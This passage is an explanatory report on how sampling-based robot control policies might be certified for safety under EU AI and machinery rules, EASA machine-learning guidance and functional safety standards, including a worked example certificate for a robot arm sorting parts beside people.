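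These duties apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Industrial robot arms are an exception because the amendment that set these dates also moved machinery to a different part of the Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI no longer apply to machinery. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the separate Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

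European aviation guidance is more detailed. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. In it, EASA asks applicants to set requirements for latency and worst-case execution time, check that converting a trained network for its final hardware hasn't harmed its behaviour, and assess differences between the training and deployment platforms. It also asks for version control, change control and reproducibility. These items cover much of what a sampler's certificate must hold fixed.

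None of the paper's twelve implementation objectives mentions random numbers drawn at run time. The paper defines a machine-learning model as a "parameterised function that maps inputs to outputs", which describes an unrolled sampler only if the start and noise count as inputs. It also asks applicants to verify stability, meaning that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. A sampler that can reach two valleys will fail this test near the ridge between them. For such a policy, it would make more sense to require that the distribution q_K changes little.

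EASA says that "gradients can be safely removed" when a network is frozen after training, because the weights won't change again. This would cause practical trouble for a Langevin sampler, which needs the energy's gradient with respect to the action at every step. A conversion tool that strips out all gradient code would break the sampler.

EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue, which adds reinforcement learning and operations with no person present. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) are also working on guidelines for machine learning in aircraft, which they planned to publish in June 2026.

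Functional safety standards don't fit samplers well. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, separates random hardware failures, for which it sets target rates, from systematic failures such as software errors, which developers control through their working methods. An unsafe draw fits neither category well, because it is random but comes from software that works as designed. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from a function that works as intended but isn't good enough, so ISO 21448 is the better fit for an unsafe draw.

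*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) presents a design from a draft of ISO/IEC's technical report on functional safety and AI, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). In this design, a back-up made without AI can take over from the learned component. The back-up can be as simple as a "fail-safe null action", which for a robot arm could mean stopping.

### An example for a robot arm

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes AMLAS-RL, a method for building safety arguments for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Its case study is a simulated vehicle that must avoid obstacles, limit its time in unsafe zones and not run out of energy. To use q_K(B|s), a certificate has to express each requirement as a set of unsafe actions. This can work for collisions, but running out of energy depends on a long series of actions, so it needs a separate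 argument.

Suppose a robot arm sorts parts beside people, and its policy chooses a target position five times a second. To keep testing manageable, the developer gives the policy readings from a tracking system instead of camera images. The system reports one of 20 positions for the part and one of 50 zones for the nearest person, so the policy can receive only 1,000 different observations. A short certificate could read as follows.

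| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Policy | All the frozen settings, including 100 steps, a fresh random start and a stop after any missed deadline |
| Unsafe set | Target positions within 0.5 metres of the zone reported for the nearest person |
| Claim | For each of the 1,000 observations, the chance of an unsafe proposal is at most one in 100,000, with 95% confidence in all 1,000 limits together. A filter with its own laser scanner misses at most one unsafe action in 10,000, also with 95% confidence. |
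| Evidence | One million independent draws for each observation, none of them unsafe, and 30,000 independent staged unsafe actions, all of which the filter blocked |
| Assumptions | The tracker reports the right zone. The filter catches the policy's unsafe proposals as reliably as the staged ones. Stopping the arm is safe. |
| Residual risk | At most one unsafe action in about 55,000 hours if the assumptions hold. Tracker errors and harms outside the unsafe set come on top. |
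| Monitoring | Log every observation, noise sequence, action and blocked proposal. Stop the arm after three blocked proposals within an hour. |
| Withdrawal | Any change to a frozen setting, the tracker, the filter or the work area; any unsafe action that gets past the filter; any stop that investigators can't explain |

Without the filter, the limit on proposals would allow an unsafe action every five or six hours, so the arm depends heavily on its filter. Multiplying the two rates gives the figure of 55,000 hours. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. The multiplication also relies on the second assumption, which the developer can't check directly because the policy produced no unsafe proposals in testing.

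The tracker is the weakest point. If it reports the wrong zone, the policy may propose an unsafe action at every decision, and a filter that misses one in 10,000 would let through about two an hour. The arm therefore stops after three blocked proposals. If the claim is true and the filter never blocks a safe action, this happens in at most about one hour in 1,200. If the tracker is wrong and every proposal is unsafe, the arm stops within a second, and the chance that an unsafe action gets through first is about 3 in 10,000. This chance assumes that the filter's errors are independent. A scanner with an obstructed view could miss every unsafe proposal and never trigger the stop.

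### Should high-stakes uses require explicit policies?

A regulator could avoid many of these problems by requiring explicit policies wherever people might get hurt. An explicit policy has no starting point, step size or stopping rule for the certificate to fix, and its running time varies much less than a sampling policy's.

An explicit policy also takes far less computation to test. A 100-step Langevin policy computes the network's gradient 100 times per draw, so the same amount of computation produces at least 100 times as many draws from an explicit policy of the same size. If none of them is unsafe, the resulting limit is 100 times lower. A deterministic policy needs only one run per observation, so a billion runs, the number of draws in the example certificate, could cover a billion different observations.

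Defenders of sampling policies can reply that explicit policies may also be random and hard to verify. An explicit policy that draws its action from a Gaussian gives some probability to every range of actions, including unsafe ones, unless the developer cuts off the tails. Large explicit networks are also far too big for current formal verification. EASA lists "non-deterministic pipelining" among the features of graphics processors that existing guidance doesn't cover, so even a deterministic network may not behave identically on every run. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which covers the working group behind the new aviation guidelines, describes AI systems in general as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". A deterministic policy can also be consistently wrong, like the one in the earlier example that steers straight at the obstacle.

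These are good reasons to require the same evidence from explicit policies as from sampling policies. But explicit policies are still less work to test, which justifies preferring them in high-stakes uses. A developer who wants to deploy a sampler in such a use should have to show that explicit policies do the task worse, including those that output a mixture of Gaussians and those distilled from the sampler.
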